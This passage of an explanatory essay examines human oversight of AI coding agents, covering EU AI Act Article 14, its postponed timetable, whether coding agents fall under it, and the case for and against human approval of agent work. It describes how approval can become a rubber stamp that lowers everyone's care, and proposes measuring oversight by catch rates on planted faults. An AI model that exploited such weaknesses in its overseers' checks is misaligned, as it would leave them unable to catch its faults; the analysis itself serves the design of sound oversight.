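These requirements describe what a supervisor must be able to do. They don't set a minimum share of faults that the supervisor must catch or limit how many systems one person may oversee. The clause on automation bias requires awareness, which may change little by itself, since reminders and training had limited effects in Skitka's cockpit experiments. A provider could therefore warn supervisors about automation bias and give them a stop button without knowing how many faults they miss. Authorities could interpret "effectively" more strictly and ask for evidence that the oversight works, but the article doesn't specify a test.

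The Act requires a second person only for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in a public place. With certain exceptions, nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it.

Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026 to most high-risk uses. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone this to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. On that timetable, no company has to comply with Article 14 yet.

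Most coding agents will fall outside it even then. The Act's list of high-risk uses covers areas such as hiring, education, credit, policing and the safety of critical infrastructure, but not writing software. Suppose a company uses a coding agent to build an AI system that ranks job applicants. The ranking system is high-risk, so Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee it while it is in use. The article doesn't require anyone to supervise the agent that wrote the code, although the provider must still meet the Act's other standards for the finished system, including accuracy and security.

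A coding agent could become high-risk if its provider intended it for a listed use, such as evaluating employees' performance or acting as a safety component in an electricity network. The Act's separate rules for the general-purpose models behind coding agents do not include Article 14.

### For and against requiring a person's approval

Accountability is the most common reason to have a human approve an agent's work. If a change to a payment system charges customers twice, somebody has to explain the decision and repair the damage, and may lose the authority to approve such changes. An agent can't bear these consequences. Someone who expects to answer for a mistake also has a reason to check the work, which participants in the silent-defect experiment largely lacked.

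A supervisor can be accountable in name for decisions they had no real chance to make. Even a conscientious supervisor can't study every change if they have 500 to approve in a week. If one causes an outage, the company can blame the supervisor, although the managers who set the workload had more power to prevent it. Accountability can improve the checking only if supervisors can refuse work or slow it down without being penalised, and managers answer for the workload.

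People also know things about the purpose of the work that nobody wrote down, such as the need for a warning about skipped records in the data-import example. This is a strong reason to involve a person, but not necessarily to have them read each finished change, because they can add the same knowledge to the requirements before the agent starts.

The power to stop an agent limits the harm from faults that nobody foresaw. It works best for actions that are slow or reversible. A supervisor can leave a pull request unmerged indefinitely, but a stop button doesn't help once the agent has emailed a customer's data to the wrong person. For actions that can't be undone, the agent has to wait for permission or be unable to take them at all, and a request for permission helps only if the supervisor reads it.

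The main objection to relying on human approval is that it can make everyone involved less careful. A manager who knows that a person approves every change may see less need for audits, and a regulator may accept the approval record as evidence that the system is under control. The supervisor may assume that the tests and the next reviewer will catch anything they miss. Each then relies partly on checks that the others have relaxed. The approval record doesn't show this, because it looks the same whether the supervisor studied the code or approved it without reading it.

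Removing the person would not solve this, because somebody still has to decide what the software is for and take responsibility for the result. A company or regulator can instead look at more than the approval itself and ask, for example, how many changes each supervisor handles, how long harmful actions go unnoticed, and what share of deliberately planted faults the supervisor catches. A company that can't answer these questions has very little evidence that a supervisor's approval made the work safer.
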